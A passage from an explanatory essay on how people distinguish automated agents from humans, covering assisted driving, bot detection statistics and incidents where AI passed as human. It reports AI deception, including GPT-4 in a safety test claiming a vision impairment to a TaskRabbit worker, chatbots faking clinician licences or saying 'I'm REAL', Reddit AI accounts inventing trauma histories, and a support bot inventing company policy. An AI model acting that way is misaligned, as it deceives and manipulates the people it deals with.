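There do appear to be recorded cases of suspected impairment when a person is in the driver's seat. Shortly after 11 a.m. on March 25, 2026, someone in Vacaville, California, called 911 about a driver who seemed to be asleep while the car kept moving through busy streets. According to CBS News' *Vacaville police arrest driver suspected of DUI with alcohol and marijuana*, the caller reported a possible DUI. The caller stayed on the line and gave updates until officers stopped the car. Electrek's *Tesla driver passes out drunk on Autopilot* adds that police first treated it as a possible medical emergency. They then arrested the driver on suspicion of being under the influence of alcohol and marijuana.

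KTVU's *Man passed out in Tesla driving through California city* identified the car as a Tesla from its door handles and its ability to drive on its own, though the police did not name the make. KTVU also called it an autonomous vehicle, but the police statement referred to "assistive driving safety features". A driver using such features must stay alert, while a passenger in the back of a Waymo can sleep. To tell whether a sleeping person in a moving car should be awake, a bystander needs to know what kind of car it is and where the person is sitting.

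Driver assistance can create the opposite problem from the one in San Bruno by making an unfit driver's car look well driven. Eleven of the guide's 24 cues concern lane position, speed and braking. Tesla's Autopilot steers within the lane, maintains speed and brakes for obstacles, so it can prevent much of the behavior that would reveal a drunk driver.

In the best-known case, on November 30, 2018, a California Highway Patrol officer saw a Tesla Model S traveling at 70 mph on Highway 101 near Redwood City at about 3:37 a.m. and noticed that the driver appeared to be asleep (Kelleher, 2018). Officers closed the highway to other traffic, pulled in front of the Tesla and slowed down, and the Tesla slowed behind them and stopped in the middle of the highway. Police had difficulty waking the driver, who failed a sobriety test. Despite its headline, Fox News' *Tesla on Autopilot pulled over with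 drunk, sleeping driver behind the wheel* notes that nobody had yet confirmed that Autopilot was on. The officers' method suggests that they expected the car to respond to a vehicle ahead even though its driver could not. Electrek reports that another driver who passed out drunk in a Model S that year tried to use Autopilot as a defense.

In a more recent case, on August 11, 2026, a driver and passenger on Highway 1 in North Vancouver, Canada, called the police about a Tesla driver who appeared to be asleep, and the passenger recorded a video. B.C. RCMP's *Two witnesses help police ticket sleeping Tesla driver on Highway #1* (2026) states that police used the video and the witnesses' description to find the driver, and ticketed her for allegedly sleeping at the wheel. The release does not mention alcohol.

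In all three cases, the observers reported what they saw of the driver, and none of the accounts mentions weaving or drifting. The guide does include a driver's appearance among its cues, such as slouching or staring straight ahead, and rates it as an excellent predictor. But an observer has to be close enough to see into the car, which is harder at night. These cases came to light because somebody looked, so they can't show how many impaired drivers pass unnoticed in cars that stay in their lanes.

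Good driving is weaker evidence that a driver is sober when the car is doing the driving. Suppose, as another invented example, that 3% of drivers on a road at night are drunk, and that over a mile 60% of drunk drivers and 5% of sober ones show at least one cue of impairment. An observer who sees no cue can lower the estimated chance that the driver is drunk from 3% to about 1.3%. If driver assistance reduced the drunk drivers' figure to 5% as well, the estimate should stay at 3% when the observer sees no cue.

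A car using driver assistance can look well driven until the system meets something it doesn't handle. In Philadelphia in 2024, a Ford using hands-free driver assistance hit stationary vehicles, killing two people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the system in the moments before the crash. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a cell phone. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on the system and misuse of it. The Ford was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Police could stop a car for that, but speeding is not one of the guide's 24 cues for drunk driving.

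The car may be better able than a bystander to detect an unfit driver. Autopilot is supposed to require regular input from the driver, and other systems also monitor the driver's attention. But the NTSB report lists the limitations of driver monitoring as a safety issue, and Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's marketing, writes that some owners bypass it.

### A false claim of impairment online

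An AI agent can also claim a human impairment to explain its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a safety report on the company's GPT-4 language model, describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker then provided the solution.

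The worker was right to suspect that the client was a machine, since being unable to solve a CAPTCHA is good evidence of that. But poor eyesight is another possible cause, and the model gave it as the explanation. That claim is awkward to challenge because blind people do have trouble with visual CAPTCHAs, and a worker who demanded proof from every client who claimed to have poor eyesight would mostly be insulting people who needed help.

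In the test, GPT-4 invented a plausible human excuse when someone asked directly whether it was a robot, though it had not been instructed to tell that particular lie. This does not establish that the model could have arranged the whole exchange by itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that the testers had given it hints, including the idea of using TaskRabbit, and that a person had operated the website for it. The system card also reports that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without human help in these early tests.

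One exchange also doesn't show how often people would believe such an excuse. It isn't clear that this worker believed it, since someone paid to solve a puzzle might do it without caring who the client was. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so the test is also a poor guide to what current agents can do unaided.

### Who answers when there is no driver?

Police can hold an impaired person responsible for driving or for refusing to stop, but the San Bruno officers had nobody in the car to hold responsible. At the time, California had no clear procedure for enforcing traffic law against driverless cars. The governor had signed a law in 2024 letting police issue notices to the companies, but it did not take effect until July 1, 2026. Arizona already let police cite driverless vehicles much as they would ordinary drivers, according to Levenson and Rosenhall.

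In California, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle can now issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to its manufacturer. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes the procedure. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it where the registration papers are kept or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer can send the notice to the company.

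The manufacturer must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it. Officers can request a priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours, if the car's behavior gave them reason to believe that it posed a clear or potential danger to others. This request is the closest equivalent to an officer's judgment that a driver is unfit, but the officer has to assess only the danger, not its cause.

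The 2024 law specified no penalties for the notice, and the memo mentions no fine for the violation itself, so the notice differs from an ordinary ticket. However, a company that fails to forward a notice on time risks having its permit restricted or losing it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that, when public safety requires it, the department can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. These limits can apply to every car with the same fault, unlike a ticket for one illegal turn.

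The regulations also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a system for overriding the car manually. Emergency officials can order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes.

If the San Bruno stop happened today, the officers could issue a notice for the U-turn, and Waymo would have to send it to the department. In Vacaville, the police could arrest the driver because a person using driver assistance is still responsible for the car. An officer who stops a badly driven car therefore still has to find out whether anyone was supposed to be driving it. If nobody was, the memo does not require the company to tell the officer what went wrong.

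## How well can people tell automated agents from people?

Most bystanders have only an agent's behavior to go on, unlike an officer who has stopped a car and can look through the window to see whether anyone is driving. They can mistake a machine for a person (a miss) or a person for a machine (a false alarm). After a miss, the bystander keeps expecting the machine to behave like a person. A false alarm mostly harms the person mistaken for a machine, whom others may ignore, insult or report.

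Studies often report accuracy, the share of all judgments that were right, but this figure can hide how often people mistake automated agents for people and people for automated agents. Suppose someone judges 100 social media accounts, 10 of which are automated.

| | Judged automated | Judged human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | 6 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Human accounts | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |

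This observer is right 87% of the time. Someone who called every account human would be right 90% of the time but would never find a machine. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are more useful measures. The hit rate is the share of machines the observer catches (6 of 10, or 60%), and the false alarm rate is the share of people the observer mistakes for machines (9 of 90, or 10%).

An observer who simply becomes more suspicious will raise both rates. Researchers therefore often combine them in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell machines from people from the readiness to accuse:

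d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The observer in the table scores about 1.5, while anyone who is guessing scores zero, however suspicious they are.

### Judging a car by how it drives

In *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?*, Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter (2021) had 24 Nissan employees and interns stand beside a test track in Japan and watch one electric car. A safety driver always sat at the wheel with both hands out of sight, so the observers had to judge from the car's movements. The car took a series of curves in five different ways and braked for a crosswalk in four, each twice. After every pass, the observers rated how automated the driving seemed on a five-point scale and wrote down why.

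In one of the five curve conditions, the car replayed a recording of the safety driver. In two others, it followed a stereotype of automated driving, steering toward the center of the road or of its lane at a steady speed. In the last two, it followed a stereotype of human driving, cutting the curves strongly and slowing down for them. Each condition received 48 ratings, and the table leaves out those near the middle of the scale.

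| What the car did | Ratings of "automated" | Ratings of "manual" |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed a human drive | 9 | 32 |
| Kept toward the center of the road | 25 | 14 |
| Kept toward the center of its lane | 19 | 18 |
| Imitated a human driver | 21 | 12 |
| Imitated a human driver, more slowly | 25 | 15 |
| Braked under the safety driver's control | 21 | 19 |
| Braked at a fixed rate | 21 | 18 |
| Stopped suddenly | 22 | 20 |
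| Braked early, then crawled forward | 21 | 22 |

The observers took cutting curves and keeping a safe distance from people at the roadside as signs of a human driver. They associated a constant speed and a central position with automation. But the human driver also kept a nearly constant speed, and observers who mistook that drive for a computer's gave the speed as a reason. The two imitations often cut curves, yet observers rated them as automated more often than manual. Observers noticed that the car steered late, came close to the edge of the road and sometimes braked in the middle of a curve.

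In every braking condition, the observers were almost evenly divided over whether the driver was a person or a machine, including when a person was braking. They agreed that the car had braked late and hard, but some thought this showed a driver in a hurry, while others thought it showed a machine that had recognized an obstacle too late. One observer decided that the driver was human because "all the robots I've seen are very defensive". Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that such judgments depend partly on preconceptions about automated cars. These preconceptions also go out of date. Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive, so an observer who expects robots to be defensive will mistake some of them for human-driven cars.

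The study was small, so its even splits are only rough. If observers leaned 60 to 40 toward calling the sudden stop automated, a group this size could still easily have produced 22 ratings against 20. The participants worked for a car manufacturer, stood in groups, and watched a slow car closely because the researchers had told them to. Pedestrians in traffic often see a car only out of the corner of an eye. But they can sometimes see roof sensors, a company name or an empty driver's seat, so the results apply best to automated cars that look like ordinary ones.

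### Which cues mislead readers?

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read short self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages. People had written some of the descriptions, and language models had generated the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly between 50% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether it was right did not help much.

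However, the participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they must have been relying on some of the same cues. The researchers compared the features that made a profile seem AI-generated with the features that AI-generated profiles had.

Participants were more likely to attribute nonsensical or repetitive profiles to AI, and these were in fact more likely to come from AI. But they also tended to see grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, though all three were more common in human writing. They thought first-person writing and mentions of family suggested a human author, but neither feature was significantly associated with either source.

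The misleading cues canceled out the benefit of the valid ones. In a separate task, other people marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without being asked who had written them. A rule that attributed a profile to AI if at least a third of its raters had marked it this way was right 58.8% of the time, which is modest but better than the 51.7% achieved by participants who tried to identify the source directly.

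A writer or a program can also exploit the misleading cues. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would think were human, and used it to select AI-generated profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The language models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Current models rarely write nonsense, so that cue now helps readers even less.

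People can also adjust their writing to look human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges then compared one text from each group and picked the one they thought was human-written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The effect is small, but it suggests that a text looks somewhat more human when its writer expects suspicion.

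### Can people find the machine by talking to it?

In a conversation, people can ask questions to test their suspicions. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with both partners at once for up to five minutes, then chose the one they believed was human. Every wrong choice therefore mistook the machine for a person and the person for a machine.

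Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real person, in 73% of games when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same persona, in 56% of games. Without the persona, they picked the two models in only 36% and 38% of games respectively, so much of the models' success came from a few lines of instructions. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, which shows that they could usually recognize a crude machine.

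In one false alarm, an interrogator mistook the human partner for the machine because the human was hostile. The interrogator judged ELIZA to be the human, with 87% confidence, and gave the reason "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

Most interrogators relied on weak methods. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, which a language model can easily imitate. They did best when they said something strange to see how their partner would react, or tried a known trick for disrupting a language model, such as telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Few interrogators tried either. Their judgments were most accurate when based on how a partner handled questions or whether it lacked knowledge that an AI system would have. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better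 at the task.

Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the win rates are also out of date. The test is also easier than everyday life in one respect, because the interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine. Someone in an ordinary online conversation usually has no reason to ask whether the other party is a machine.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had groups of three chat by text for ten minutes to rank survival items, discuss a moral dilemma or invent a movie plot. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents with ordinary names, instructed to write casually, make occasional slips and never admit to being artificial. The 786 participants did not know that any teammates might be AI until after the chat, when the researchers asked them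 to judge whether each teammate was a person or an AI.

Participants judged 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones to be AI. This gives a d′ of about 0.12, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Of the 462 times participants called a teammate AI, they were right 217 times, or 47%. Since AI agents made up 44% of the teammates, being called AI was almost no evidence of being AI. Participants did rate the agents as slightly less human than people on a seven-point scale (5.1 compared with 5.4), so they may have noticed a difference but been unable to use it to identify the agents correctly.

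The conversations contained far more evidence than the participants used. The researchers trained a statistical model on features of the messages and tested it on groups that were not in the training data. In groups with two people and one agent, it identified the agent 95% of the time. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", had a more varied vocabulary and wrote in a more positive tone. This result may not carry over to other agents, because the agents in the study all followed similar instructions and the model was trained on examples labelled with the correct answers.

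Participants were more likely to call a teammate AI if that teammate replied quickly, and they took a conversational style as a sign of a person. People who typed fast and kept to the task therefore risked being mistaken for agents. But speed did not distinguish agents from people in the mixed groups, and across all the groups the agents were slower, because the researchers had each agent check the chat about every 25 seconds and post only about half the time. The agents also scored higher than people on conversational style.

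People have done better in some other recent tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents tried to identify one another in group discussions. The human judges were right 72% of the time and the AI judges 47%. The agents wrote much longer messages than the people, which may have helped, although length alone did not explain the results. Unlike the teammates in the chat study, these participants had a reason to look for machines because they were taking part in a Turing test. The overall accuracy of 72% also does not show how many of the mistakes were false alarms.

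Live video gives people more to examine. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent on a video call, learned afterwards what it was, and then said how long they had taken to realize it. Some said they knew within ten seconds, from its facial movements or because it was "super laggy". Others said they took up to a minute and mentioned that it never moved or kept repeating their phrasing, and some said they never realized. Participants may have taken longer than they reported, because people who have just learned the truth can easily believe they suspected it all along.

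Lag is a risky cue. The telephone callers described at the start blamed delays on the other person's character, and a video caller who knows about AI agents may take the same delay as proof that the other party is a machine. A person with a poor internet connection could be misjudged either way.

### How does disagreement make people suspicious?

On social media, people's political opinions also affect whom they take for a bot (an automated account). In *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) showed 491 Americans liberal and conservative replies to tweets and asked them to rate the source of each reply from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans rated the liberal replies 3.7 on average, while Democrats rated them 3.2. For the conservative replies, the average was 4.4 among Democrats and 3.8 among Republicans.

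Readers' own politics affected whether they suspected that a tweet came from a bot, since members of the two parties disagreed about identical tweets. It could be reasonable to treat a tweet's politics as evidence, because bots have promoted conservative causes more often than liberal ones. But that evidence would justify the same suspicion in every reader, so it cannot explain the disagreement.

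A second experiment tested whether people showed the same bias with real tweets. It used eight from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that tried to disrupt US politics in 2016, and eight from accounts the researchers judged to be human. The 498 participants gave the Russian tweets an average bot rating of 4.3 and the others 3.3, so they could partly tell the two apart. The political bias was just as strong for both, so people can have some ability to recognize bots and still accuse their opponents too readily.

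However, the difference between 4.3 and 3.3 is hard to interpret as evidence that people can detect bots. The Internet Research Agency employed people to write posts, so some of its "bots" may not have been automated. The researchers also chose human accounts that bot-detection software had rated as very unlikely to be bots, which may have made their tweets easier to recognize as human.

Other studies have found the bias more clearly in some groups than in others. *Disagree?* (Wischnewski et al., 2021) asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter accounts. The researchers expected participants to see an account as a bot more often when they disagreed with its opinions, especially if it was unclear what the account was. The results supported this only for participants who were more familiar with social media. *Don't Agree?* (Vierjahn, 2021), a summary of this and two related surveys from the researchers'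 university, describes the effect more broadly, as a tendency of each party's supporters to suspect the other's content. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a later pair of studies with 452 and 619 participants, also found that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots.

In the 2021 study, the more experienced users were the ones who showed the bias. Perhaps people have to know that bots exist before they can use them to explain away an opinion they dislike. Some may also use "bot" as an insult, without believing that a machine wrote the post. Researchers cannot easily tell an insult from a sincere belief using a rating scale, and the person accused may not be able to tell either.

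### Can software settle the question?

Someone who suspects an account is automated could check it with impartial detection software, but according to Vierjahn, participants who used such software mostly did so to confirm an opinion they had already formed. The software also makes mistakes.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, then the most popular bot detector among social scientists. Botometer scored each Twitter account from 0 (most likely human) to 1 (most likely a bot), and researchers chose a threshold above which they counted an account as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Many should have been easy to classify, because they belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament or to self-declared bots.

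Botometer did fairly well on a common measure, scoring a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human account about 85% of the time. The results were much worse when the researchers simulated a population in which 15% of accounts were bots and applied a high threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used. Of the accounts it flagged, 41% belonged to people, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts came only from German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

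These false alarms included 27 politicians. Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 by hand. They found one who had automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had not tweeted during the study. Botometer worked better for American politicians than for German ones, which suggests that users who write in a language other than English are more likely to be falsely accused.

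An account's classification could also depend on the day it was checked. About 7% of the German politicians and 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the threshold at least once during the three months. Someone who checked a politician's score on the wrong day could have cited it as seemingly objective evidence that the politician was a bot.

Botometer's developers released an improved version in 2020, and Twitter has since become X, so these exact error rates are out of date. The simulation still shows how a detector can rarely mistake people for bots and yet be unreliable when it flags an account. The figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the human accounts in the mixed sample, but people so outnumbered bots that these accounts made up two-fifths of everything it flagged.

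### Why are most accusations wrong when machines are rare?

The chance that an accused account really is automated depends on three quantities. Let h be the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and s the share of accounts that are automated. Then:

P(automated | accused) = (h × s) ÷ (h × s + f × (1 − s))

A detector that flagged 90% of automated accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of people would perform much better than the participants in any of the experiments above. The table shows how it would perform on 1,000 accounts.

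| Share of accounts that are automated | Machines accused | People accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a share of 10%, it would flag 90 machines and 90 people, and below that share most of the accounts it flags would be people. The human judges in the 2026 chat study, with a hit rate of 31.7% and a false alarm rate of 27.6%, would do far worse. If 5% of accounts were automated, only about 6% of the accounts they flagged would be automated, compared with 5% if they flagged accounts at random.

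Nobody knows what share of Twitter accounts are bots, and the answer depends on what counts as a bot. Twitter estimated about 5%. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) compare this with a 2017 academic estimate of 9% to 15% and Elon Musk's claim that it could be up to 20%. They point out that both Twitter and Musk had interests at stake. The academic estimate came from the developers of Botometer, a bot detector, so it may reflect some of the detector's errors. All these figures predate today's AI agents.

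The share of all accounts that are automated may not be the figure an individual user needs. An automated account that posts all day reaches people more often than a person who posts once a week. Similarly, automated cars can account for a larger share of the short stops at a crosswalk than of the traffic. Someone judging a single reply needs to know the share of automated accounts among those that post such replies.

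Users tend to assume that bots are common. Participants in experiments by Yan, Yang and colleagues guessed on average that 32% of social media accounts were bots. Their average guess rose to 38% after they tried to sort 20 profiles into bots and people, without learning whether they were right. The researchers suggest that participants generalized from the few profiles they saw, but the experiments had no control group, and answering the same question twice may itself have affected the guesses.

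Overestimating the share of bots makes an accusation seem much more reliable than it is. Someone who used the 90% detector and believed that 32% of accounts were bots would expect about 81% of its accusations to be right. If the true share were 5%, only 32% of the accusations would be right. Accusers can't rely on their own confidence either, because participants' ratings of their ability to recognize bots had almost no relationship to how well they did. Those whose confidence rose most during the task tended to do slightly worse.

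A second piece of evidence can strengthen a weak accusation if it is independent of the first. If 5% of accounts are automated, the odds that a given account is automated start at 1 to 19. When a detector that flags automated accounts at nine times the rate of human ones flags the account, the odds rise to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. If an equally good, independent test also flags it, the odds rise to 81 to 19, or 81%. For example, one test might use the wording of the account's posts and the other their timing.

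Several people making the same accusation may add much less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would. The readers of the dating and job profiles partly agreed with one another because they shared mistaken ideas about how machines write. If ten people call an account a bot because it replies quickly and sounds scripted, they may all be making the same mistake about a person who types fast.

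## What goes wrong when online agents are taken for people?

People who seldom suspect a machine rarely accuse a person of being one, but they sometimes mistake a machine for a person. How much this harms them depends on what else the mistake leads them to believe. Readers who think a person wrote a comment may also believe that the writer lived through the events it describes. A customer who thinks an employee answered an email may assume that the employee knows the company's rules.

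Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents involving AI agents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, "unclear agent role", covers people who did not know that they were dealing with an AI, what its role was, or on whose authority it was acting. They found it in 88 incidents, about 13%. In 63 of these, the agent had low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each action, usually by chatting with it. In the other 25, it had high autonomy, meaning that it made decisions and acted on them by itself.

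### What can the incident counts show?

The incidents come from two public repositories of AI failures and controversies, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang and colleagues searched these for records that involved one of 98 agent products, carried the tag "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, had caused no actual harm or failure, or had failed in a way that did not involve the people using or encountering it.

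The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that this search had excluded and found 23 eligible incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of all eligible incidents. But all 23 fit the existing categories of failure, so the list of categories is probably more complete than the counts.

The 88 incidents do not show how common any failure is, because there is no record of how many times people dealt with agents without trouble. The repositories also contain only publicly reported cases, and Wang and colleagues warn that these may overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism.

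Cases where people mistake an agent for a person are especially likely to go uncounted, because people who never discover the mistake can't report it. One of the 88 incidents involved a program running on GPT-3, an early language model, which answered questions on the discussion site Reddit for about a week in 2020. It posted hundreds of comments, some of them about suicide, and readers upvoted them, believing a person had written them. None of the users who had talked to it identified it as a program, and the incident might have gone uncounted if an engineer hadn't eventually done so.

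Many of the 88 incidents also concern users rather than bystanders. For example, some chatbots on Meta's AI Studio offered therapy, claimed to be licensed clinicians and gave invented license numbers. In another case, a chatbot with an invented persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

Whether the mistake itself did harm depends on what would have happened if the people involved had known they were dealing with a machine. Sometimes the outcome would have been the same. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore their place. That member would have lost the place even if they had known about the agent.

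### Invented lives on a debate forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-generated replies there from accounts that appeared to belong to people. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the experiment.

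The researchers' software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the community's style.

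For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winning reply was not harmful. The software then waited at least ten minutes before posting it, so no reply arrived implausibly fast.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that also had the poster's inferred details | 18.0% | 13–25% |
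| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as the human ones. Personal details made little difference. The model trained to sound like the community did worst, but the other replies also came from different models.

The comparison favors the AI, because the human figure covers all direct replies, including careless ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. Even so, the AI replies that used personal details did better than about 99% of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and better than 98% of the experts among them, who had already earned many deltas.

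The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but left out those that were later deleted, so these results cover only 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI replies earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The AI replies were therefore probably more persuasive than the average human reply, at least by the forum's own measure. A delta records what someone said in public soon after reading a reply, and the researchers did not check whether the change of mind lasted.

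The experiment cannot show how much the AI replies gained from passing as human, because the researchers did not label any of them as AI-written. Readers assumed that people had written all the replies, so this assumption alone can't explain why the AI's did better.

However, the AI accounts had an advantage over honest users because they could claim any life story that suited the argument. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators as saying that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

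Readers can check the logic of an argument, but they have to trust the writer about personal experience. Suppose someone argues that a policy harms abuse survivors and adds that they are one. A reader who learns that software wrote this can still consider the argument but has to discard the testimony. A person could tell the same lie, so the deception isn't entirely due to automation, but a reader who knew the writer was a machine would not have believed the story. *Can AI Change Your View?* doesn't report how many replies contained such claims or whether those replies earned more deltas, so we can't tell how many people were persuaded by invented experiences.

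The researchers said that nobody on the forum ever raised the concern that AI had written the replies. Users found out in April 2025, when the moderators posted about the experiment. The post included a statement from the researchers, who asked to remain anonymous. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosing the AI would have made the study infeasible.

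The moderators objected that the researchers had not asked permission and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators as writing that people do not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon".

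A university ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but said that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

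When an AI falsely claims to have been raped, a reader who changes their mind partly because of that experience has been given evidence that does not exist. Some readers argued in the comments under Retraction Watch's article that the source of a persuasive comment does not matter, because the words have the effect and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. This is a reasonable defense of a sound argument that an AI happened to write, but it doesn't cover an invented experience.

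The forum may have suffered as well. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Any such harm came from people discovering the deception. Human members may also now face more suspicion when they describe their own lives. If the AI had disclosed what it was, the forum's rules would have excluded its comments, and neither harm would have occurred.

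### A support agent's authority

In April 2025, programmers using Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed the company's support address and quickly got a reply from "Sam". According to eWeek, Sam wrote that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Fortune reports that Sam also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

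Sam was an AI support agent that had invented the policy. CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that the customer did not suspect that Sam was an AI and posted about the exchange on Reddit. Other users took the post as official confirmation of a change that would disrupt their daily work. Many complained, and some said they had canceled their subscriptions. Fortune calls it a wave of cancellations, but none of these accounts gives a number.

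In response to the complaints, Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologized and explained that there was no such policy. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Truell blamed an AI hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) and a bug in how the software managed login sessions.

The bug would have annoyed customers no matter who answered the email, but Sam's reply made things worse by presenting the bug as company policy. Customers can expect a company to fix a bug, but they have to accept a policy or leave. Some left because of this policy, which nobody at the company had adopted.

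It's less clear how much of this resulted from taking Sam for a person. A customer who knew Sam was automated might still have believed the reply. Customers had good reason to think Sam spoke for the company, because the company had put it in charge of answering their emails. Companies also routinely send correct automated messages, such as receipts and password resets, and people rightly treat them as official.

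Human support staff make mistakes too, but an employee who announces a new policy has usually read or heard about it somewhere. A language model can make an equally confident statement that has no basis. A customer who knew that Sam was a language model might have asked for a human to confirm the policy before posting about it. A label on Sam's email would have helped the people who read about the policy on Reddit only if the customer had mentioned the label.

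The main fault was the invented policy, though the human name probably made it more believable. A human employee who invented the same policy would have caused much the same trouble. The company could have prevented the trouble by having someone check Sam's answers about policy, whatever name they were signed with.

### An ally in a board game

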